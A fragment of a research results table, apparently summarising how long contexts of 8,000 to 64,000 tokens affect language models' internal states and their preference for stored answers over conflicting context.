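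| Long | Sparser final states between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens; distance from the no-context state not measured | Two models give more stored answers in conflicts, while short filler has opposite effects in different families | Moderate for the output in those two models; no evidence of movement towards the stored answer |
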